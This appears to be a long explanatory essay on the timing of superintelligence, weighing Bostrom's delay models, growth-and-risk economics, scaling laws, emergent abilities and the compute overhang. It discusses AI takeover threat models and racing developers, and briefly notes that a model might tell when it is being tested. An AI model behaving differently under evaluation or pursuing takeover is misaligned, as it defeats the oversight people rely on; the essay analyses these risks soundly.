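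(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that everyone dies at once. That holds for any risk up to about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years instead, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Few people would accept a 97 per cent chance of death, however long they might live if they survived. Bostrom likewise observes that most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them. When he adds this caution to his models, the best launch date moves later. It also moves later when he adds a preference for years that come sooner, unless life after the launch would be so much better that impatient people want to reach it quickly.

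When waiting is an option, the best length of delay depends on how fast safety research progresses. A short delay is enough if progress is rapid, but if there is hardly any, waiting achieves little and people keep dying in the meantime. The longest delays make sense when progress is fairly slow but still useful. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before fully deploying it. He expects safety work to go fastest once researchers can examine the actual system, with an initial burst of a few weeks or months followed by about a year of slower but still rapid progress.

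Faster chips could help with the first half of that plan, but they don't ensure that anyone carries out the second. A company that reaches the finish sooner because of better hardware may skip the pause if a rival is close behind. Bostrom also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

Bostrom's 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, leaves the impersonal side of the question for later work, so it doesn't withdraw his earlier verdict on hardware. When he posted it online, he added that deciding which timeline is best overall would mean weighing other important factors too. Even so, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, called the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Haggstrom was 58 and feared that AI might kill him before he reached 65. By Bostrom's reasoning, older people should generally want an earlier launch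 than younger ones, but someone who expects the launch to kill him has no reason to want it sooner.

### Is the world more dangerous than it looks?

Bostrom's verdict assumes that the risks of waiting are small compared with those of AI. Kenzi Amodei (not Dario Amodei of Anthropic) challenges this in *Superintelligence 27* with an argument about aliens. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars, yet nobody has seen a sign of a civilisation spreading out from any of them. Some obstacle, known as the *Great Filter*, must stop almost every star from producing one. It may lie in our past, if life hardly ever begins, or ahead of us, in which case it will probably stop us too.

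Kenzi Amodei argues that the filter probably isn't the kind of AI that Bostrom fears. A machine that killed its makers and colonised the galaxy would be as visible as its makers would have been, and nobody sees such machines either. If the filter lies ahead, it is more likely to be something else that happens before superintelligence arrives. State risk could then be much higher than Bostrom supposed. If it were 5 per cent a year, a year's delay would be worthwhile only if it cut a 10 per cent step risk by at least 4.7 percentage points.

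The argument that the filter lies ahead is more controversial. It starts with two universes that seem equally likely. In one, a single civilisation reaches our stage. In the other, a million do, and all of them die soon afterwards. One way of reasoning is that people at our stage should think the second universe is a million times more likely, because it contains a million times as many civilisations in our position. Without that step, the filter could just as well be behind us. One reader in the guide's discussion thought the known risks looked far too mild to stop nearly every civilisation, which also suggests that we have already passed the filter. Another objected that an AI could destroy its makers without then spreading into space, so the fact that we see no alien AIs doesn't rule out AI as the filter.

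The argument is a fair reason to take unknown dangers more seriously, but a weak reason to want faster chips. An obstacle that stops almost every civilisation would presumably have stopped those that developed computers quickly too. Faster computing could also bring the danger closer, if it is a technology that someone invents using computers.

### Who can tell when we have enough?

Bostrom suspected that hardware was already good enough for most of the ways it helps people to communicate and deliberate. Kenzi Amodei's other objection is that people could have made the same plausible-sounding claim at almost any time. In the 1800s, they probably thought they had plenty of machines, and in the 1960s they probably thought they had plenty of computing power. If a trend has kept producing benefits that nobody predicted, it is hard to know that it has stopped doing so.

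Events since 2014 support this objection, because developers could not have trained today's chatbots on the hardware of that time. Bostrom may have underestimated what more computing could do, even within his narrower category of communication and deliberation. But the objection only raises the estimate of hardware's benefits. Someone who takes the impersonal view could accept the objection and still think that a slightly higher chance of losing the whole future outweighs those benefits.

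### Can growth carry humanity through the danger?

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) make a more systematic argument for speed. They agree that humanity is probably living through a "time of perils", but argue that if governments regulate well, faster technological progress is likely to reduce the total danger or leave it unchanged.

Their simplest model includes only state risk. The yearly danger δ depends on the level of technology, A, which always rises. At any given level, people may know how to make a weapon but not how to deter its use, or how to make a virus but not a vaccine. Total risk is the danger at each level multiplied by the time spent there:

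X = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

The chance of surviving forever is e^(−X), where X is the yearly risk added up over all time. Faster progress raises dA/dt, the rate at which technology advances, so people spend less time at each dangerous level. If a dangerous stage carries a risk of 0.5 per cent a year and lasts 40 years, humanity has about an 82 per cent chance of surviving it. If progress is twice as fast and the stage lasts 20 years, the chance rises to about 90 per cent. The yearly risk may jump when growth speeds up, because the most dangerous technologies arrive sooner, but the total risk still falls.

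In this model, stopping progress permanently is fatal, because any constant risk eventually destroys humanity. At a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand years. This is a strong argument against a permanent halt to technology, but a much weaker one against a delay of a few years, especially if people use the time to make the next step safer.

The result changes when safety policy depends on time instead of the level of technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which risk rises in proportion to technology and safety measures scale it by 1/(1 + t)², where t is time. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, total risk over time is finite and humanity has about a 14 per cent chance of surviving forever. If it grows as (1 + t) to the power 1.5, the total is infinite and the chance falls to zero.

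They think well-chosen policy would prevent this. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they should be willing to give up more consumption for safety. Risk may therefore rise at first and later fall, as some kinds of pollution do. Expecting faster growth also makes survival more valuable, which is a reason to spend more on safety before the growth arrives.

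They then add step risk, which they call transition risk, by making the yearly danger proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. When ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the danger each year but halves the number of years, so speed has no direct effect on the total danger. When ζ is 2, doubling the speed makes each year four times as dangerous and doubles the total. This could happen if researchers ran many risky experiments at once and couldn't use what they learned from one to make the next safer. Faster growth could still reduce risk by encouraging better safety policy, so the overall effect is unclear.

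Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore conclude that faster AI development is preferable if three conditions hold: AI will speed up technology in general, the danger depends mainly on the state of technology or rises no more than about proportionally with the speed of progress, and policymakers will choose the best balance between consumption and safety. They say the result has no bearing on how strictly to regulate the use of AI, or on whether to slow particular sectors.

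Those conditions make it hard to apply the result to hardware under today's laws. We can't assume that present policies are the best possible, and companies and governments have not shown that they reliably tighten safety rules as fast as technology improves. More chips may also speed up AI long before they speed up all the protections against it. The model assumes that technologies arrive in a fixed order, but faster hardware could change whether dangers or defences come first.

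### Does the far future deserve so much weight?

The impersonal case for delay usually rests on *longtermism*, the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority. If vastly more people could live in the future than are alive now, even a tiny reduction in the chance of losing that future can outweigh enormous benefits today.

Some critics accept that reasoning for an asteroid but not for AI. An asteroid could end intelligent life on Earth, whereas AI systems that replaced humanity might build their own civilisation. To apply the same reasoning to AI, someone who cares impartially about all minds would have to show that the AI systems' lives would be worth less than ours. Killing eight billion people would still be a terrible crime, but the loss would be closer in scale to the benefits that AI could bring to those same people.

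The criticism is correct that the argument from huge numbers needs an assumption about what would replace us. But the numbers still matter, because nobody knows whether the systems that replaced us would feel anything. If there is a fair chance that they would not, a takeover could waste much of the value that the future might have held. The size of that chance depends on facts about consciousness, which chip forecasts won't settle.

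Critics also doubt that anyone can predict the effects of a delay over millions of years, since experts can't agree on what a housing policy will do over twenty years. But extinction is permanent, so a delay that prevented it would have permanent effects. It is harder to tell whether a delay would prevent extinction or only postpone it.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that many longtermists regard AI as the leading threat to humanity's existence in this century. If the arguments for that threat are weak, a large part of the practical case for longtermism weakens too, and poverty, global health or climate change may deserve more attention by comparison. The case for delay would also weaken. A year's delay can't remove more step risk than exists, so if the step risk were only 0.05 per cent, no safety research done in that year could make up for 0.1 per cent state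 risk.

The most practical objection is that technologies usually become safer through use. Aircraft and anaesthetics improved because people saw what went wrong and fixed the next version, and a pause would interrupt this process. This argument is good when people can survive the mistakes, but weak when a mistake would kill everyone. Sandberg adds that when people solve problems by learning from experience, slower change helps by giving them more time to gain it.

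### Less time to notice mistakes

Faster computation packs more events into each second, but people still need about as long as ever to notice a problem, discuss it and decide what to do. A fast machine can therefore do serious damage before its operator understands that something is wrong. This is Sandberg's own worry about speed, and it does not depend on superintelligence or on the far future.

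This has already happened in financial markets. Delays in automated trading fell from about a second around 2000 to milliseconds by 2010, too short for any human trader to compete. In 2013 the Israeli military posted a tweet recalling the Yom Kippur War of forty years earlier, and oil prices jumped. Checking the message would have taken traders too long. Once prices were moving, they had to account for what everyone else was doing as well as what was true.

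Exchanges use circuit-breakers, automatic rules that halt trading when particular warning signs appear. They react at machine speed, but only to events that someone specified in advance. Sandberg fears that they create a false sense of security but fail to stop other kinds of trouble.

Drone pilots face the same mismatch. As the rest of the system gets faster, the pilot becomes its slowest part, but making a morally responsible decision takes time. The pilot can expect blame both for being slow and for acting wrongly. With nuclear missiles, the time available to decide depends on distance. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, just long enough for a telephone call between leaders, but only about 5 minutes between Islamabad and Delhi. This example shows that human judgment is of little use when there is no time to exercise it, but it is not evidence against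 computing, because faster computers didn't make the missiles fly faster.

Speed can also make systems safer. Japan's earthquake warning system stops trains before the shaking reaches them, and a car's airbag computer has to decide within 15 to 30 milliseconds of a crash whether to inflate the airbag. A controller has to react fast enough to keep a system from swinging back and forth. If the controller and the system speed up together, the system stays as stable as before. The danger comes when the controller is too slow for the system, and faster chips increase that danger whenever the controller is a person or a parliament, because they speed up only the system.

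This problem can sometimes be addressed without slowing hardware. Sandberg thinks governments are unlikely to control the growth of technology in general, but they can impose speed limits on particular activities, such as a short delay on every stock trade. These limits work when people know which activity to slow, so they are less useful against dangers nobody has foreseen.

### Would anyone use the extra years?

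The largest disagreements are about the size of the step risk, whose lives to count, and how much safer a year of extra work would make the transition. The last matters most to the choice between speed and delay, and has the least evidence. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* suggests that a year of alignment research might cut AI risk by about one percentage point, starting from 50 per cent. That figure is a guess, but if it is right, it would be enough to justify a year's delay under either moral view at today's death rate.

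In Gan's model, the benefit of a pause depends on what safety researchers learn during it. In his main scenario, a month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3 per cent of all later danger. A year's pause at the start, with no growth in computing power, then cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent. If nobody learned anything during that year, the same equations would put the chance at just under 76 per cent, slightly worse than with no pause. Gan chose the 8.3 per cent to reproduce the 40 per cent, which was the AI Futures Project's guess about the effect of a strict safety regime, so the 40 per cent isn't a finding. He says nobody has measured how much danger safety research removes.

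His formula still shows how productive the research would have to be. At his assumed rate, a year of work would reduce a 10 per cent step risk to about 3.7 per cent. At a tenth of that rate, the risk would fall to about 9.1 per cent, which at today's death rate is just enough to justify the delay for someone who counts only living people. At a hundredth, it would fall to about 9.9 per cent, and waiting would be justified only on the impersonal view, by a very small margin. Given how uncertain the research is, the impersonal case for delay is fairly robust, while the person-affecting view could easily support either choice.

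Slowing hardware is also a clumsy way to gain time. In Gan's model, a lab that would have used half its compute for development can wait a year while its computing power quadruples, then follow the same development schedule with an eighth of its compute and give the rest to safety research. Halting the growth in computing power would remove that advantage. But the growth helps only if the lab waits, and the same chips would also let it develop faster.

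Competition makes waiting less likely. Sandberg cites a model of several teams racing to build the first transformative AI, in which safety work slows a team down. The teams tend to end up with an unsafe system, and the danger is greater when they know how far the others have got. The people deciding when to launch may also value their own longer lives more than the lives of future generations. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that such people should accept bigger gambles than humanity as a whole should, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the risk. For example, a developer who would not launch at a 30 per cent chance of disaster might launch after a year of safety progress had cut the chance to 15 per cent.

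## How does added computing power become capability that nobody planned?

Training, not a programmer, produces the rules that a language model follows when it answers a question. With more computing power, training usually produces better rules, and the developers don't need to know what has changed inside the model. A company can therefore end up with a model that has abilities nobody planned.

### What developers choose and what training finds

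The developer picks an architecture, data and an objective. The architecture determines what arithmetic the model does with its input and how many adjustable numbers, or *parameters*, it has. The data are mostly text, cut into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The objective is a score to improve, which for a language model is usually how well it predicts the next token.

Training starts with random parameters. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next, calculates how a small change in each parameter would have affected the error, and adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce it. It repeats this for trillions of tokens. For each token, prediction takes about two FLOP per parameter, and calculating the corrections takes about four more. Training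 a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes a total compute C of roughly 6 × N × D FLOP.

Nobody teaches the model grammar or arithmetic. But if a text contains "17 + 25 =", a model that can add will predict the next token better than one that can't, so training favours parameters that let the model add.

Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argues that general methods that exploit more computation have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. By 1997, massive search had overtaken chess programs built on researchers' understanding of the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later, when programs also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Vision researchers once designed programs to look for edges and simple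 solids, but have since abandoned that approach.

Sutton thinks researchers keep making the mistake of building in human knowledge because it does help for a few years. Then much cheaper computing arrives, and the hand-built parts get in the way. He wants "AI agents that can discover like we can", with only the methods of discovery built in, above all search and learning.

Sutton chose his examples to make the point, and better methods mattered too, as they did in chess. But the essay describes very well how today's models came about. One consequence, which Sutton doesn't dwell on, is that engineers who leave the solution to training, rather than building it in themselves, have to find out afterwards how it works.

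### What ten times the compute buys

In 2022, DeepMind published the best-known scaling law for language models. Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will say next. A and α describe how the error due to limited size shrinks as the model grows, and B and β describe how the error due to limited data shrinks as the training data grows. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

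The team used its findings to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. If ten times the compute is split equally between parameters and tokens, each grows by a factor of about 3.16, the square root of ten, and the loss falls to 1.69 + 0.056 + 0.118, or 1.86.

Those constants were slightly wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a chart, and found that the published formula fitted them badly. The original paper had rounded its exponents too coarsely, and the fitting software had stopped too early, which the original team confirmed. The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

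| Constants | Loss at Chinchilla's size | Loss with ten times the compute | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 fit | 1.94 | 1.86 | 1.69 |
| 2024 correction | 1.97 | 1.92 | 1.82 |

On the corrected figures, ten times the compute removes about a third of the removable error. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token, so this is equivalent to raising a typical probability from 13.9 to 14.6 per cent. Improvements this small have separated models that couldn't do three-digit addition from models that could.

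The correction did not change the main practical finding, that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate, with around 20 tokens per parameter. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) reanalysed the same chart with a more exact method and reached the same result, but with more than forty times the uncertainty claimed in the 2022 paper. Before Chinchilla, developers had followed an earlier law that favoured much bigger models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the law's creators had extrapolated from the early stages of training runs. DeepMind's own Gopher had four times as many parameters as Chinchilla and used the same compute, but it did worse on nearly every test. So compute alone doesn't determine a model's ability, and experts were allocating it badly until 2022.

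Even the average error is hard to predict across large gaps in compute. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to small training runs and used it to predict the error of bigger ones. The predictions were poor, and they got worse as the gap in compute widened. Other scaling laws are hard to check. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) reviewed more than 50 papers on scaling laws and found that most left out details needed to reproduce their results.

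The formula is also becoming outdated, because it covers only the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, often ones whose answers a computer can check, and training makes the approaches that worked more likely next time. Because the model is rewarded for succeeding rather than for imitating people, it may find methods that were not in its training text.

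Developers also let the finished model reason for longer or try several times before it answers. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) studied repeated attempts at programming problems, counting a problem as solved if any attempt passed the tests. The success rate rose predictably with the number of attempts, and extra attempts helped more when the model had received more training compute. Compute used in training and compute used in answering therefore reinforce each other, at least where there is a way to pick out the right attempt. Training and repeated attempts are versions of the learning and search that Sutton recommended.

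### Average error says little about particular skills

Suppose that one token in 10,000 is a digit in the answer to an addition problem. A model that guesses among the ten digits has a loss of 2.3 on those tokens, which falls to zero if it learns to get them right every time. Learning to add would therefore lower the average loss by only about 0.0002. A developer watching the loss curve would not notice this, because ten times the compute lowers the loss by more than 200 times as much.

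*On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) also distinguishes overall error, which is predictable, from specific abilities, which may not be. In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2024), the physicist Anthony Aguirre lists abilities such as planning, reasoning and keeping track of the state of the world. Models of the time had nearly all of them to some degree, and developers had specifically designed in almost none. Aguirre wants hard limits on compute, but developers describe their position in similar terms. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI expected to see systems soon that do days or weeks of human work, and admitted that "we do not know how to think about" systems that could do centuries of it.

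### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. The paper collected dozens of examples. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on simple arithmetic as training compute grew by several orders of magnitude, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step did not help until training compute reached about 10²³ FLOP.

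One test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance on the main version of the test, and its developers suggested that a model with a different design might do better. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same basic design and about eight times the computing power, so a new design wasn't necessary.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. For example, a test of sums with five-digit answers might give the model a point only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time then scores about 3 per cent. At 80 per cent accuracy per digit it scores 33 per cent, and at 95 per cent it scores 77 per cent. Steady improvement in the skill therefore produces a score that stays near zero and then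 rises sharply.

Wei and colleagues had already considered this and thought it couldn't be the full explanation, because they also saw jumps on multiple-choice tests, which don't require long answers. But multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold, because a model gets no credit for raising the probability it assigns to the right option until that option becomes the most probable.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their idea on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they gave partial credit for correct digits, the jumps became smooth curves, and when they used more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the claimed jumps appeared under just two all-or-nothing scores. They also created jumps in image models by choosing a strict enough score.

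This probably explains most of the published examples, but not all sudden change. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists didn't think it fully explained emergence away. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that performance on some tasks rose sharply only once a model's loss fell below a threshold, even with continuous scores. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes small models that learned addition and were then tested on longer numbers. The results of runs that differed only in their random seed fell into two clusters, even with a continuous score. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once. The last two results come from small models and may not carry over to large ones. If they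 do, two training runs with identical budgets could produce models with different skills.

Smooth improvement is only partly comforting to anyone worried about dangerous abilities. Many real tasks are all-or-nothing, since a program with one wrong line may not run. If a task has 50 steps and the model gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, it finishes about 8 per cent of attempts. At 99 per cent per step, it finishes about 60 per cent, so a modest, smooth improvement has made a useless system useful. Schaeffer and colleagues do offer hope of predicting such a jump, provided that somebody was already measuring the individual steps.

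### Forecasts that work and forecasts that don't

Researchers have since tried to predict test scores from compute. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) examined four of the supposedly emergent BIG-Bench tasks, using many more models than the original studies. The scores followed smooth S-shaped curves, and researchers could often predict the steep part of a curve from models that scored barely better than chance.

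In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined existing data on how test performance depends on loss. They found that a simple linear trend fitted closely in only 39 per cent of cases, and that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely.

Krajewski and colleagues, working at Apple, skipped the loss and went straight from compute to accuracy:

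−log Q = A/C^α

Here Q is the share of questions answered correctly, C is training compute, and A and α are new constants fitted separately for each test. The researchers used this formula to predict scores on twelve tests for models with up to 6.7 times the compute of those used for the fit. The predictions missed by 2 percentage points on average, and by 5.6 on school maths problems. That's a good result, but a 6.7-fold increase is only about 14 months of growth at the current rate for frontier training runs. Their biggest models used less than a ten-thousandth of Grok 4's compute, and they kept the design and the data mixture fixed, whereas rival companies vary both.

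In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the score a good developer can expect to reach with a given amount of compute. They took thousands of models that developers had refined after the text-prediction stage and drew a curve near the top of the scores at each level of compute. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the curve gives 83 per cent on a test of following instructions and 54 per cent on hard maths problems. On four of six tests, the curve from one period held for the next to within 2 percentage points. In maths, newer models kept scoring above the curve.

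This is evidence that the relation between compute and ability can be stable for a while. It doesn't show that anyone can forecast the abilities of the next generation of larger models, because Zhang and colleagues compared periods only over the range of compute that both covered. The maths result also means that a given amount of compute can produce more ability next year than it does now.

Human forecasters have also underestimated how quickly models would improve. In 2021, 73 of them predicted the best score that any model would reach on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects from law to chemistry. Their average prediction was 57.1 per cent for June 2022 and 63.4 per cent for June 2023. The model Chinchilla reached 67.6 per cent by March 2022, passing the June 2023 forecast fifteen months early.

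That's one test and one group of forecasters, so it can't show that people always underestimate AI. The final surprise came from better use of compute, not more of it, since Gopher used just as much as Chinchilla and scored 60 per cent. Chinchilla had also trained on four times as much text, so it was more likely to have seen the questions, although its developers thought this was less of a problem for MMLU than for some other tests. Later scores don't settle the matter, because researchers moved on to a harder version, MMLU-Pro, whose scores can't be compared with MMLU's.

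All these forecasts extend a curve of scores on an existing test, and somebody has to think of an ability before they can write a test for it. The forecasts therefore can't cover abilities that nobody has thought of.

### Ability without understanding

Conversational programs illustrate Bostrom's point that hardware can partly stand in for good software. People tried for decades to write programs that could hold an open-ended conversation, and failed. Training produced them without anyone working out how conversation works. If more compute keeps improving the result, developers' understanding doesn't limit how capable a system they can make.

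The system's developers can't work out from its design where it will fail, though that doesn't mean the system is dangerous. Someone who writes an addition program can show that it works for every pair of numbers, but someone who trains a model to add can only try some sums and hope the others come out right too. Developers therefore have to rely on testing, which covers only the situations that the testers thought of, and even less if the model can tell that it is being tested.

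People have often used technologies before they could fully explain them. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for a century before Carnot explained what limits their efficiency, and doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked.

The history of steam engines is a fair reply to anyone who thinks we should never use what we don't understand, but it works less well against the worry about scale. A bigger steam engine pumps more water and may burst more violently, but it doesn't gain new kinds of ability, so experience with one engine was a good guide to the next. Developers make language models much larger partly in the hope that they will do things earlier models couldn't, and experience with the earlier models doesn't cover those new abilities. There is also less time to learn, since the theory of steam had a century to catch up, whereas frontier training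 compute grows about 3,000-fold in five years at the current rate.

Optimists have a better answer in *interpretability*, the attempt to find out what a model's internal numbers do. Researchers can examine every number in a trained model. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes structures they have found, including internal representations of arithmetic and neurons that respond to the same content in different languages. More compute should help, because researchers can run more experiments on a model and use other models to sort through the results. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that a claim of a new ability is stronger when it rests on a mechanism as well as test scores. If researchers could routinely find such mechanisms, they might spot an ability before it showed up in use.

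But the same compute also makes bigger models, which leave more to explain. Which effect is larger depends partly on how companies divide their chips between development and safety research, and Gan's racing company gives far more to development. Developers can use scaling laws to estimate roughly how much another tenfold increase in compute will reduce a model's loss, but nobody has a similarly accepted formula for how much it will improve understanding. More compute might well help understanding catch up one day, but under present incentives there is little reason to expect this to happen automatically.

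### What if more compute stops helping?

Some prominent researchers doubt that compute alone will take AI much further. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that predicting text doesn't give a machine a proper understanding of the physical world. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants to combine neural networks with explicit rules and symbols. Ord stresses how much extra compute each gain requires.

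The scaling law supports some of this. Under the corrected formula, a model trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens can't get its loss below 1.89, however large it is, so reducing the loss further requires more data. By the 2022 estimates, a model with 10 trillion parameters would need about 216 trillion tokens, more than 150 times what Chinchilla used. It would also need 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If frontier runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would reach that about two years after Grok 4, which could easily be before enough text is available.

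*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a forum essay by a computational neuroscientist, argues more broadly that a shortage of new data will limit AI progress. Most written knowledge is in books and on the internet, and developers already use much of it. New knowledge requires experiments, which take time however clever the experimenter is. Programs could teach themselves Go because a computer can simulate the whole game, which is impossible for the whole world. One commenter objected that people learn from far less text than language models do, so better methods must be possible. The neuroscientist replied that evolution may have done much of the brain's training in advance.

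The essay is right about experiments, but it underestimates how much a model can learn without new text. In mathematics and programming, as in Go, a computer can often check the answer, so a model can learn from its own attempts. There was also little sign of a general slowdown by September 2026, when the leading score on Epoch AI's capabilities index was still rising steadily. But that index can't separate the effect of compute from the effect of better methods, so its rise doesn't refute the doubters, who mostly predict that compute alone won't be enough.

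Aguirre, who fears rapid progress, partly agrees with them. In 2024 he gave only a 30 per cent chance that scaling up existing techniques alone would bring planning to a high human level, and a 40 per cent chance for reasoning. But he thought other known techniques would probably supply what was missing. So they disagree mostly about how hard the remaining ideas are to find.

If the doubters are right, the cures and discoveries that Altman hopes for would need new ideas as well as new chips. Bigger training runs would produce fewer surprises, and researchers would have more time to understand the models they already had. But the abilities those models already have would still get cheaper, so a plateau would do little to reduce fears of misuse.

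The doubters could also be right about only some fields, which might be worse than a general plateau. Progress could continue where a computer can check the answer but slow down where someone has to run an experiment. A computer can usually check whether an attempt to break into a system worked, while finding a cure depends largely on trials in patients. Extra compute might then keep improving the skills that people fear while the benefits they hoped for fell behind.

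## Is a large stock of chips dangerous in itself?

Chips do nothing until someone runs a program on them, but the number of chips limits how much can change in the weeks after somebody builds a much better AI system. If data centres already hold millions of chips, the system's owner can start huge numbers of copies almost at once, rather than waiting for factories to make more chips, as they would have to if chips were scarce.

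### Three ways to build up an overhang

Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, called this a "computing overhang", a term Muehlhauser had also used in a 2012 paper with Anna Salamon. They imagined that Moore's law continued while the software for human-like intelligence proved extremely hard to work out. Whoever finally developed it would already have vast amounts of cheap computing power to run it on. AIs could soon outnumber people, and each might think thousands or millions of times faster than a person.

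The arithmetic is less far-fetched now than it was in 2014. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 200 billion FLOP to produce one token. At ten tokens a second, which is faster than people talk, each copy needs 2 trillion FLOP a second, so an H100 at full speed could run 500 copies. The 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025 could run 10 billion copies, more than the world's population. But chips run far below full speed when producing tokens, and no existing model of that size can do everything a person can.

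People also use the word for chips that pile up while developers pause, and for chips that become free when a training run ends. Those chips become free because training a model takes far more compute at once than running a copy of it. Building AI faster affects these situations differently, so an argument that holds for one may not hold for another.

### What a training run leaves behind

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, and generating one token takes about 2 × N. The compute that trained the model could therefore generate

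6ND / 2N = 3D tokens

The size of the model cancels out. If it was trained on 20 trillion tokens, the same amount of computation could generate 60 trillion. If training took 100 days, the same cluster could then generate 600 billion tokens a day. A worker who produced ten tokens a second for eight hours would produce 288,000, so the cluster would match about 2 million such workers. That is equivalent to about 700,000 copies of the model running around the clock at the same speed.

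The real number would be much lower than 2 million, because chips produce text less efficiently than they process it in training. During training, a chip can process thousands of tokens together because it already has the whole text. When a model writes, it must finish each token before starting the next, and each time the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, which can take longer than the arithmetic. Operators get around this by serving many users with each fetch, but every conversation also takes up memory, which limits how many a chip can handle at once. If these problems cut output to a tenth, the estimate would fall from 2 million workers to 200,000.

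Not every token is useful work, either, because models often write long private workings before they answer. If only one token in ten ends up in something useful, the estimate of 200,000 workers falls to 20,000. Even those 20,000 would make mistakes, and many jobs involve more than producing text.

By contrast, accounting for reinforcement learning, which the formula leaves out, raises the number of copies. If a developer uses as much compute again for reinforcement learning within the same 100 days, it needs a cluster twice as large, which can then run twice as many copies.

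So even if the estimate is a hundred times too high, a company would still have a large new workforce on the day training ends. This has been true of big training runs for some time without causing an upheaval, partly because the models needed a lot of supervision and partly because developers wanted the chips for customers and for the next run. The danger depends on how much a copy can do without supervision, which the calculation doesn't measure.

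### Altman's case for hurrying

Some people have concluded from the overhang argument that developers should build AI quickly, before too many chips pile up. Altman made the best-known case for this in February 2023, in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*. OpenAI uses "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI systems that are generally smarter than humans.

Sam Altman distinguished how soon AGI arrives from how fast it then improves, known as the speed of *takeoff*. He wrote that the safest combination was an early arrival and a slow takeoff. In the passage reproduced in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, he said that an early arrival made a slow takeoff more likely "due to less of a compute overhang". He also thought an early arrival would make coordination easier.

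If the world's stock of AI chips keeps tripling every year, as it roughly did in 2025, a breakthrough that comes three years later will come when there are 27 times as many chips. With an earlier breakthrough, the system would be rare and expensive to run, and people could get used to it while its owners waited for more hardware. Someone who agrees with Bostrom that safety research goes fastest on an actual system could sensibly accept an earlier breakthrough in exchange for slower progress afterward.

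A company can decide to build AGI sooner, but how fast AGI then improves depends mostly on the technology. If the takeoff is fast anyway, hurrying will have shortened the time before AGI without lengthening the takeoff.

One reader on LessWrong also thought Altman had the size of the overhang backwards, because in 2023 companies could still increase their computing power greatly just by spending more, so an AGI that arrived very soon would have had plenty of room to expand. Later growth supports this, since frontier training runs that grow fivefold a year grow 125-fold in three years. Another reader took Altman to mean that if everyone stopped work for ten years, chips would improve so much that AGI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop. That is a reasonable worry about stopping completely and then restarting, but a weak argument against working more slowly.

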